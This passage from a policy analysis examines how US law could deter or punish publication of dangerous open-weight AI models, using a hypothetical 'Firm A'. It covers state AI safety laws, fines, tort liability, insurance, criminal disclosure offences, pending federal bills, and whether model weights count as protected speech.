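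Cimino adds that the draft does not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with a clause that bars every other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic may think the clause leaves export controls alone because Commerce runs them. If so, the revised draft should make that explicit, since a developer's lawyers would argue the opposite.

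Anthropic's stated goals are also broader than its draft. In its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company calls for authority to block or deter dangerous deployments "beyond what exists in current law", with fines that are tied to global revenue and rise for repeat offenders. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, which would include Firm A's model. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including legislation to put evaluators inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI draft would.

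The critics are mostly right about hosted models, because a petition with a high burden of proof is a weaker tool than a letter that takes effect on arrival. Open weights are different because the published exclusion makes Commerce's power over a first upload doubtful today, and a lawyer seeking an order against Firm A would struggle to name a law the firm was about to break. Anthropic's draft would create such a law, so the government would have a proper case to bring before a judge if it could meet the test in time, though it would lose some of its power to frighten Firm A with a letter.

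The draft most needs work on speed. Cimino compares its process to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replies that the workplace law supports the critics' case, because the Labor Secretary can get a restraining order lasting up to five days against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He wants AI models to be taken offline before the arguments are heard too, because some AI disasters would be impossible to undo. He also takes the risk of abuse seriously, and prefers a formal power that a company can quickly challenge to the improvised one the government used in June.

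Anthropic could largely meet this objection while keeping the judge's role. The draft could let the court freeze a release for five days on a sworn preliminary showing, and apply the full burden of proof only at the hearing that follows. If the government turned out to have no case, Firm A would publish on the following Wednesday instead of Friday.

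## Setting fines and liability for damages

If Firm A publishes its weights before a court can stop it, the government can still fine the firm, and people whom the model later harms can sue for damages. Fines and damages deter the firm only if it expects them to cost more than the release is worth.

### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all set fines for developers of frontier models, but only California's are in force. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers don't need a safety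 framework or outside audit until 2028.

None of these laws forbids publishing weights. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) penalises a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious safety incident or breaks its own safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* penalises the same violations, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which also penalises skipping the yearly audit.

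| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can bring the case | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Fine for having no disclosure statement on file | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

These fines apply only to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Firm A has the revenue, but its current model is too small, so it could publish the weights without posting a report. Its larger next model would come under all three laws, because each counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment. Firm A could still publish that model's weights if it posted its report at the same time.

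Suppose the company publishes its next model in 2028 with neither a framework nor a report. If each missing document is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $2 million in California and $4 million in each of the other two states. The total of $10 million is less than two days' revenue.

The duty to report incidents also has less effect on an open-weight developer. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns the facts. But Firm A can't see what others do with its model, and it doesn't have to report an incident it never hears about.

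The rule that developers must follow their own frameworks comes closest to penalizing the release itself. If Firm A promised in its framework never to publish a model that could help make biological weapons, publishing one would be a violation. However, the laws set no minimum for what a framework must promise, so a developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. California and New York also give a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and explain the change. Firm A could apparently drop its promise, publish the weights the next day and wait until the end of the 30 days to explain why.

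New York's law was originally much closer to a ban. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It has no such bar, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it cut both maximums by 90%. The American Enterprise Institute thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair defence of the state laws, but their fines are meant for missing paperwork, so they are a poor guide to the penalties a publication ban would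 need.

### California's vetoed bill

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from making a model public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

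The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. If Firm A had spent $300 million on computing power to train its next model, it would have risked a fine of up to $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one. But the state could collect only if the violation had harmed someone, involved theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments that added this limit also removed the bill's criminal penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024).

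Basing fines on training cost is attractive because the cost is fairly easy to check. But training cost has little to do with the harm a model might do or the profit from releasing it, and the fine for an equally capable model would shrink every year as computing gets cheaper.

Much of the fight over SB 1047 concerned open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that the bill would punish the original developer for other people's misuse, and that its shutdown requirement would restrict open-source work. The shutdown objection was weak against the final text, which covered only copies that the developer controlled. The bill also required reasonable care rather than a guarantee against harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have counted as the developer of the resulting model.

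Li had a better point about misuse through cheap fine-tunes, which can remove a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars. The original developer had to test for such changes and take care to prevent harm from modified copies. But read literally, the definition counts a light fine-tune as a modified copy only if it cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all of them. The drafters probably meant to count only those that cost less. A new statute should say explicitly that cheap fine-tunes count, because they are the most likely route to misuse.

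In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on open models.

### How large a fine would have to be

Firm A expects to gain $150 million from publishing its model's weights, through new customers for its paid services, easier hiring and outside programmers who improve its software. A firm that cares only about money will publish if that benefit exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. That chance is often low for tax evasion because officials miss many cases, but a company that publishes weights under its own name wants people to notice, so officials will notice too. If the government is also sure to win in court, the firm's decision depends on the size of the fine and on whether the firm can pay it.

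| Fine | Firm A pays | Left of the $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $1 million | $149 million |
| 3% of yearly revenue | $60 million | $90 million |
| $1 million a day, ending after a week | $7 million | $143 million |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | Nothing, and a loss of $215 million |

A $1 million fine is small compared with what Firm A would gain by publishing. A fine of 3% of revenue, the EU's usual maximum for general-purpose models, is substantial but still leaves the firm with a large net gain. The fine would have to reach 7.5% of revenue to cancel the gain, or 12.5% ($250 million) if Firm A's lawyers gave the government only a 60% chance of winning.

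The daily fine could be the weakest or the strongest in the table, depending on what the law counts as a day of violation. If the offence is the upload, it is over within hours and Firm A owes $1 million. If the offence is keeping the page online, Firm A can end it by deleting the page, even after thousands of people have copied the file. If the offence lasts as long as the weights are public, Firm A cannot stop the fine from growing.

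An endless daily fine would have the same weakness as a daily contempt fine, since Firm A can't bring the copies back. It might also be unconstitutionally excessive. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that taking $357,144 from a traveller who had failed to declare it was grossly disproportionate to the offence.

A better penalty would combine a large lump sum for the upload with a daily fine only for what Firm A can still do, such as taking down the page and telling repositories which files to remove. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's fine of at least $1 million a day would work like this daily fine, since a developer that published without joining the federal testing programme could presumably stop it by joining. By then, however, the test results could no longer affect the release.

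A fine set as a percentage of revenue is small for a small company, even if its model is dangerous. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay $600,000 under the 3% rule. The start-up could never pay a fixed fine of $150 million, and its owners would lose no more than the company itself, so the fine would deter them less than its size suggests. The owners of a firm that is about to fail have almost nothing to fear from a fine, and they may see publishing its model as a respectable last act. When a US company is liquidated, purely punitive fines rank behind the claims of ordinary creditors, so the state may collect nothing.

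Firm A could also set up a small subsidiary to publish the weights. SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for large developers. SB 1047 went further by requiring courts to ignore the corporate structure if affiliated companies had set it up to unreasonably avoid liability. A publication ban should copy that rule and make the parent company pay.

### Suing Firm A for negligence

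Fines go to the state, and anyone the model has harmed must bring a separate claim. The three state laws do not affect existing claims, but the New York and Illinois laws specify that they create no new right to sue. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

Suppose a criminal gang downloads Firm A's model, retrains it to remove its refusals and uses it to attack a hospital's network. Two patients die, and local businesses lose money when the hospital closes. The gang is abroad and has no assets that a domestic court could seize, so the patients' families sue Firm A.

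Their most obvious claim is negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Under a well-known test that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose Firm A had reason to expect, before the release, a 2% chance of attacks costing $20 billion in total. The expected harm is $400 million, which is more than the $150 million the firm would lose by not publishing.

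That looks like negligence, but keeping a useful model private also deprives the public of its benefits. If those benefits are worth more than $250 million, publishing was reasonable on these figures. A jury would have trouble estimating them, so the families would do better to point to a cheaper precaution that Firm A skipped, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or offering hosted access first.

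Businesses that lose only money in a cyberattack probably can't recover it from whoever published the model weights. Courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, as California's Supreme Court did in 2019 when businesses sued over a huge gas leak that had forced nearby residents to leave. A cyberattack that cost a billion dollars and injured nobody could therefore lead to very little liability.

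Firm A's main defence is that the gang committed the crime. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against companies whose fertiliser products had allegedly gone into the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. The products were safe until the bombers altered them, and the court did not consider such misuse foreseeable. *Weirum v. RKO* (1975) weakens Firm A's defence. California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable after its contest led two teenagers to race along a highway and force a driver off the road, because the station had created that risk.

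If Firm A had retrained its own model to see what attackers could do with it, its position would be closer to the radio station's, because it could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable afterwards. According to PYMNTS, New York's original RAISE bill would have held a developer responsible for harm through someone else's conduct only if that conduct was reasonably foreseeable and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. That is a sensible test for open weights, but the final law dropped it.

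### Product liability and strict liability

The families might also argue that the model was a defective product. They would first have to show that weights are a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that a mushroom encyclopaedia was not one, after readers had needed liver transplants, though it suggested that software might be different. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a design claim over the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead. Some such claims do not require proof of carelessness, but for a bad design most courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to negligence. Giving the weights away could be another obstacle, since product liability developed around commercial sellers.

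Retraining complicates liability more here than in negligence. New York's highest court ruled in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) that a manufacturer was not liable after a customer cut a hole in a machine's safety gate and a worker's hand went through it. Retraining a model to remove its refusals looks very similar to cutting that hole. Other states are more willing to hold a manufacturer liable if it could have foreseen the change, and Firm A published the weights partly so that people could change them.

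Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, the company pays even if it took every precaution. This would suit the families best, but it is the least likely to succeed under current law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential modern statement of the rule, requires a high risk that remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A model that is dangerous because criminals misuse it does not meet that test. A legislature could impose strict liability by statute, so the families would not have to argue about what Firm A should have done. But the firm would also have to pay for attacks it had done its best to prevent, and opponents could fairly say that no maker of general-purpose tools faces such a rule.

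### Tracing the harm through a stranger's fine-tune

Under any legal theory, the families must show that the gang used Firm A's model and that the attack would not have happened without it. An expert with the gang's copy could probably identify the original even after light retraining, which defeats a fingerprint but changes the weights only slightly. If the gang deleted its copy, or used the model only to train a smaller one, the expert may have nothing to compare with the original.

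Firm A will then argue that another open model would have served the gang just as well. If the gang could have downloaded a Chinese model of similar ability just as easily, the families may lose on this point even if they win on every other. The first developer to publish a new dangerous capability therefore faces a much greater risk of liability than those that follow.

Even if the families win, they may collect little. Many states divide responsibility among everyone at fault and make each party pay only its own share, at least for some losses. If a jury in such a state put 90% of the blame on the gang, the families would collect 10% of their damages. A disclaimer in the model's licence probably won't affect their claims, because it can bind people who download the model but not a hospital's patients.

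### Ability to pay, and insurance

Damages should in theory deter Firm A better than a fixed fine, since they grow with the harm, but the firm can't lose more than its assets. With the same 2% chance of a $20 billion disaster, and assuming victims always recover their full losses, expected damages are $400 million, far more than the release is worth. But if Firm A has only $3 billion in assets, its expected cost is 2% of that, or $60 million, and it would publish, just as it would under the 3% fine. Liability would stop the firm only if it had at least $7.5 billion to lose.

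As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where a disaster nearly happened, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. This would work only if a smaller case comes before a disaster, and courts would have to award punitive damages without the malicious or reckless conduct they normally require.

Compulsory insurance is the more common solution. If the law required cover for the full $20 billion and the insurer agreed with the 2% estimate, the premium would be at least $400 million, so Firm A would not publish. An insurer would also want to test the model before quoting a price. A safer model would get a lower premium, and no official would have to decide which releases to allow.

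Insurers probably would not sell such a policy. They have no claims history to price it from. They can normally cancel or renegotiate a policy when the danger grows, but Firm A's weights would stay in circulation after the policy ended. The market has also been moving away from such coverage. Since January 2026, the standard business liability forms that many American insurers use have let them exclude generative AI.

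Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price–Anderson Act, each large reactor site carries about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion. AI companies could set up a similar pool, which would pay victims even if the firm responsible had failed. But careful members would pay for harm caused by careless ones, and developers that never publish weights would object to insuring those that do.

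### The safe-harbour proposal

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed rewarding companies for publishing weights. The reward would be a safe harbour from antitrust law, which the leading AI companies want so that they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models by Chinese rivals. A company that used the safe harbour would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute wants to give developers an American alternative to the Chinese models that many now use by default.

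The proposed safe harbour covers only antitrust claims, so the hospital's patients could still sue Firm A for negligence. The usual objection to a safe harbour is that it leaves victims unpaid, which would be a serious flaw if this one blocked injury claims. Here, the people who might go unpaid are customers and competitors harmed by the companies' cooperation.

In an injury case, passing the evaluation would help Firm A show that it had taken reasonable care, though probably not conclusively. A fixed schedule could count against the firm if emails showed that it had rushed the evaluation to meet a deadline.

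If Congress wanted to shield open-weight developers from injury claims, it could pair the shield with a compensation fund, as it did for childhood vaccines in 1986. Congress pays for that fund with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and injured people can claim from it without proving the manufacturer was at fault. Free downloads bring in no money to tax, so to pay for an AI fund, Congress would have to charge developers for each release or take a share of their revenue.

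## Making publication a crime

Fines, damages and insurance premiums all come out of a company's money. Making publication a crime also lets courts imprison the people behind the release, even if their firm has no money left. But the prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the hardest to prove will usually be what the defendant knew or intended.

### The act and the mental element

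A statute could define the act fairly simply as making a working set of weights publicly available without permission. The repository's upload log would normally prove it.

The mental element is more complicated because someone can know they are uploading a file without knowing that the law covers it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle altered to fire automatically, which its owner said it had never done for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. Courts would probably read an offence of publishing weights the same way unless Congress clearly said otherwise. Firm A's chief executive would have to know that the model had failed the official test, for example, but would not have to know which section of the statute made that important.

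A drafter could require one of these mental elements:

- **Knowledge:** the defendant knew what the model was and that nobody had given permission to publish it.
- **Recklessness:** the defendant consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the weights would cause serious harm.
- **Intent to harm:** the defendant wanted someone to use the weights for a crime.

Congress could also require wilfulness, as the export-control offence does. Wilfulness usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact generally counts as knowing it, so Firm A's chief executive could not escape liability by leaving the regulator's letter unopened.

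Recklessness is a less sensible compromise than it looks, because the word "unjustifiable" would require jurors to consider the whole debate about open models. If the chief executive expected a 2% chance of a disaster and large benefits for medicine, the jurors would have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk.

### Existing crimes of disclosure

American law already punishes people for disclosing certain kinds of dangerous information.

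| Law | What it forbids | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 USC 2274(a) | Disclosing restricted nuclear data | Intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation | Life |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 USC 2274(b) | The same | "Reason to believe" that someone will use the data in either way | 10 years |
| Invention Secrecy Act, 35 USC 186 | Publishing an invention under a secrecy order | Knowledge of the order, and wilfulness | 2 years |
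| 18 USC 842(p) | Distributing instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use them for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans to | 20 years |
| New Jersey, 2C:39-9(l)(2) | Distributing printable gun files to unlicensed people in the state | None stated | 5 years |

The Invention Secrecy Act comes closest to a rule for model weights because it can stop people from publishing their own work. When someone applies for a patent, the government can order them to keep the invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. Publishing the invention despite an order is a crime only if the person acts "with knowledge of such order and without due authorization", but sincerely disagreeing with the order is no defence. The act also lets inventors claim compensation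 for damage caused by an order, which none of the main AI bills offers developers.

New Jersey's 2018 statute makes it a crime to distribute, "by any means, including the Internet", digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. The recipient must be someone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The definition of "distribute" includes publishing, sharing and offering a file, "whether for pecuniary gain or not". The statute does not mention intent to harm anyone. A general rule in the state's criminal code fills the gap by requiring knowledge when a statute names no mental element. A hobbyist who posts a pistol design for other hobbyists can therefore be guilty even if nobody ever prints it. (The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit has ruled on a free-speech challenge to the statute, which bears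 on whether weights count as speech.)

Section 842(p) is much narrower. Sherman Austin, a young Californian who ran an anarchist website, received a one-year sentence under it in 2003 for a bomb-making guide on the site. Someone else had written the guide, but Austin pleaded guilty to distributing it with the required intent. A chemistry teacher or publisher without that intent can distribute similar information lawfully.

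### What good faith is worth

Firm A's executives want customers and prestige, and would be horrified by an attack. They would not be liable under an offence modelled on section 842(p). They know that some people who download the model will probably misuse it, but the section's second branch requires knowing that a particular recipient intends a violent crime. Such an offence would punish a terrorist sympathiser who leaked weights, but it would not stop an ordinary company from publishing them.

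Under a rule like New Jersey's or the Invention Secrecy Act's, good motives are irrelevant to guilt, though they may reduce the sentence. This is harsh, but if the law names the model and the firm has received the notice, its executives know that publishing is a crime and can challenge the decision in court before publishing.

The "reason to believe" wording in the Atomic Energy Act would be the worst to copy. It covers helping a foreign nation as well as harming the United States, and any useful model published online will help some foreign nation. A law on weights with the same wording would make almost every open-weight release a crime, even one that does the United States no harm. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this problem because it applies only to a small category of nuclear information.

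### Who can be charged

A company is generally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Firm A could therefore be guilty if one manager decided to publish the weights, but probably not if an employee leaked them out of spite.

In a large organisation, knowledge can be spread so widely that no single person knows enough to be guilty. Firm A's testers may know that the model failed, while the people who publish it do not. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury convict the bank by adding together what different employees knew. Other courts have been sceptical of this approach, and it does not help to convict an individual.

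The statute would work better if it required Firm A's chief executive to sign a certificate, before any release, that the model has passed or has permission. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress adopted a similar rule for financial reports. A chief executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification is wilful.

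Without a certificate, an executive who orders the release is still as guilty as if they had uploaded the file themselves, provided they have the required mental element. The Supreme Court has occasionally allowed convictions of executives who lacked that element. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem. But his offence was a misdemeanour and the fine was $250. Applying the same rule to a crime with a long prison term would be unfair.

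A manager's order is not a defence for the engineer who uploads the file. But an engineer who honestly believes the regulator has approved the release lacks the knowledge the offence requires.

### Defences and the sentence

The statute should include defences for a publisher who had permission, relied on written official advice, or reposted weights that were already lawfully public. Sharing weights privately for research should also be exempt. An employee who thinks the firm is hiding a dangerous test result should be able to give the evidence, and if necessary the weights, to the regulator. If employees could do that, there would be little reason to excuse someone who published the weights online as a protest.

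The disclosure crimes suggest two levels of maximum sentence. Knowingly publishing a model after the government has refused permission resembles violating a secrecy order or New Jersey's law, so a maximum of two to five years would be consistent with those penalties. If the publisher also intended a violent crime, a 20-year maximum would match section 842(p).

Fines under federal criminal law could be larger than the old statutes suggest. A general provision, 18 USC 3571, allows a court to fine a defendant up to twice the gain from the crime. Firm A expects $150 million from the release, so in principle its fine could reach $300 million. But the government would have to prove the gain to a jury, and gains such as better hiring and reputation are hard to value. A judge can also decline to use this method if it would complicate the sentencing too much.

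### The Sanders and Hawley bills

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with much longer prison sentences. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban under which nobody could "develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence. Individuals who tried to break or get around the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business.

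The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The prison term under the Atomic Energy Act is longer, at least 25 years for knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon.

The summary does not mention weights or open-weight releases, and it does not specify a mental element. But putting a superintelligent model on the internet would very probably count as deploying it, so the ban would cover publication as well as every other use. The definition is especially important for open models because it includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Anyone can modify published weights, so Firm A would be responsible if its model could easily be modified to reach that level.

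Sanders and Casar's wording is also somewhat broader than the bill's reported definition, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives as a system that *beats* human performance in *most* domains or tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That is a fair criticism of the summary's version, since today's best models match ordinary people at a broad range of written work. The bill's version is harder to meet, but a criminal statute should still specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert, because a jury would need to know.

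Firm A's current model is more likely to fall under another part of the bill. Stan reports that work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would pause immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Firm A's model exceeds that threshold. The sponsors' summary applies the penalties to both the pause and the ban, but it describes the pause as one on development. Training a successor would clearly violate it, but it is less clear whether publishing a finished model would. After the pause, an advanced system would need federal approval before deployment, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The same report describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it.

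Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would prohibit exporting AI "technology or intellectual property" to China. The bill never mentions weights or publication, but it defines the banned material as anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, which plainly includes weights. It also borrows the broad meaning of "export" from export-control law, so a public upload would probably count as an export.

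The bill has no exception for published material. The Commerce Department's regulations do, but it is doubtful that their exception would limit a separate ban written by Congress. Commerce would have to issue new regulations under the bill and might include an exception in them. Unless it did, the bill would probably make most American open-weight releases illegal, regardless of the model's size or danger.

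The criminal penalty applies only to people who act "willfully", and its maximum sentence, taken from export-control law, is 20 years in prison. The civil penalty applies whatever the person knew or intended. The bill also bans importing Chinese AI technology, so an American student who downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, knowing that this was illegal, could face prison too.

A separate part of the bill forbids Americans to "intentionally" carry out AI research with Chinese institutions or send them research information. Violators would face fines of up to $100 million for an organisation and $1 million for an individual, plus the loss of federal contracts and grants. This part has no prison term, but it would add the offence to the crimes for which the government can deport a permanent resident. Firm A would have a better defence here, because several of the clauses on sending information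 cover only transfers "directly" to China or a Chinese entity.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warn that the bill could stifle American innovation and damage the technical lead it is meant to protect. The bill's definitions support their concern. It defines AI to include any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover a spreadsheet.

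### What prison adds to fines

Even a small risk of prison might deter the founders of a start-up that could never pay its fine. It could also deter people at a rich company, which can often reimburse an executive's fine but cannot serve a prison sentence for them. Every employee needed for the release would have a personal reason to refuse, or to warn the regulator.

A criminal offence can also help the government act before the weights are published. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so the statute would have to punish attempts explicitly. Police could then arrest someone who had begun uploading the file. If two or more people have agreed to publish, prosecutors can charge conspiracy as soon as one of them takes a step towards it. These powers do little against someone abroad unless the country they are in agrees to extradite them.

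Longer prison sentences would probably deter publication less than their supporters assume. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more than a longer sentence does. Since Firm A would publish openly, a five-year sentence should deter its executives nearly as well as a 20-year one. An anonymous leaker is more likely to escape, and the best response to that risk is tighter security around the weights.

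The main drawback of criminalizing publication is its effect on lawful research. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a conference talk in Las Vegas on the security of electronic books. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold software that removed their copy protection, which was a crime under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A month later the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he would not publish a weakness he had found in Intel's video encryption, because he feared prosecution under the same law. A law against publishing weights could similarly deter a university group that was unsure whether its fine-tuned model was covered. An official list of prohibited models would remove most of that uncertainty.

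The ElcomSoft case also shows how hard it can be to prove a mental element. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Sklyarov in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted the company in December 2002. Jurors reportedly thought the product was illegal but doubted that the company had meant to break the law. A trial over model weights would be harder still if the model had failed a classified test, because the government might have to either reveal some of the test to prove that the executives knew the result or drop the case.

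### Three versions applied

Suppose Congress requires a licence to release frontier model weights, and the agency refuses one for Firm A's model because it gives substantial help with biological weapons. The chief executive reads the refusal, believes it is badly mistaken and orders the release anyway. A manager tells an engineer that the licence was granted, and the engineer uploads the file. An hour later, a student who has heard only that a new model is out posts a copy on a personal website.

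| | Knowledge: publishing while knowing there is no permission | Recklessness: consciously ignoring an unjustifiable risk of mass casualties | Intent: wanting someone to use the weights for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Guilty | Possibly guilty, depending on the test results and on how the jury sees the benefits | Not guilty |
| Engineer | Not guilty, because of the manager's lie | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
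| Student | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Slightly different facts would change some of these answers. If the engineer had seen the refusal letter, the knowledge version would make the engineer guilty too, though a prosecutor might prefer to offer immunity in exchange for evidence against the chief executive. The manager who lied would be guilty in any case, for causing the upload. The student would also be guilty under the knowledge version if they left the file up after receiving an official notice. A fine would be enough for a first offence of that kind, because other copies would probably be available by then.

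The recklessness version would also discourage testing, since a chief executive who had read alarming test results would be easier to convict than one who had ordered no tests. The knowledge version avoids this if the statute also makes it a crime to publish a model above the compute threshold without submitting it for testing. The chief executive could hardly claim not to know how large the training run was or whether the firm had submitted the model.

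## Whether model weights count as speech

A chief executive on trial for publishing model weights would almost certainly argue that the First Amendment protects the upload. A firm facing a licence rule or an injunction would make the same argument earlier. The amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", so a judge would first have to decide whether publishing a large file of numbers is speech.

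Lawyers call the question of whether the First Amendment applies to an activity "coverage". If the amendment does not cover publishing weights, a ban only has to be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and almost any ban would pass. If it does, the government has to justify the ban under one of several stricter tests, but the ban could still be upheld. For example, the amendment covers a rock concert in a public park, but a city can still limit the volume. No federal appeals court has ruled on model weights, so both sides argue from cases about other computer files.

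### Encryption programs and DVDs

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which controlled the export of encryption software, refused him permission to share the program or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. The trial judge thought even machine-readable object code was a language the First Amendment protects.

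In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with Bernstein on narrower grounds. It found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and to check each other's work. The majority gave no opinion on object code because nobody had offered evidence that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a building tool. Although *Bernstein* is the most famous source of the slogan "code is speech", the opinion binds no court because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

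*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code can do matters only when judges weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

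In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the publisher of a hacker magazine posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, decided whether code was speech by looking at who received it. It held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, while what a program conveys to an ordinary user sometimes is. Code that one programmer shares with another is speech if a person can learn something from it, even if it is object code. Corley still lost because the law he had broken targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs.

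*Corley* is the most useful of these cases for Firm A because it extends to machine-readable code. *Junger* concerned only source code, and weights are not source code.

### The printable-gun ruling

The most recent appeals decision came on 12 February 2026 from the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. The case was brought by Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. It challenged New Jersey's law against distributing such files to unlicensed people, arguing mainly that all computer code is speech.

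In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for a unanimous court that code can be speech, but that courts may not assume it is, because all code performs a function and some code is purely functional. Anyone claiming protection must show that the specific use of code restricted by the law involves communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

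The court told judges to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

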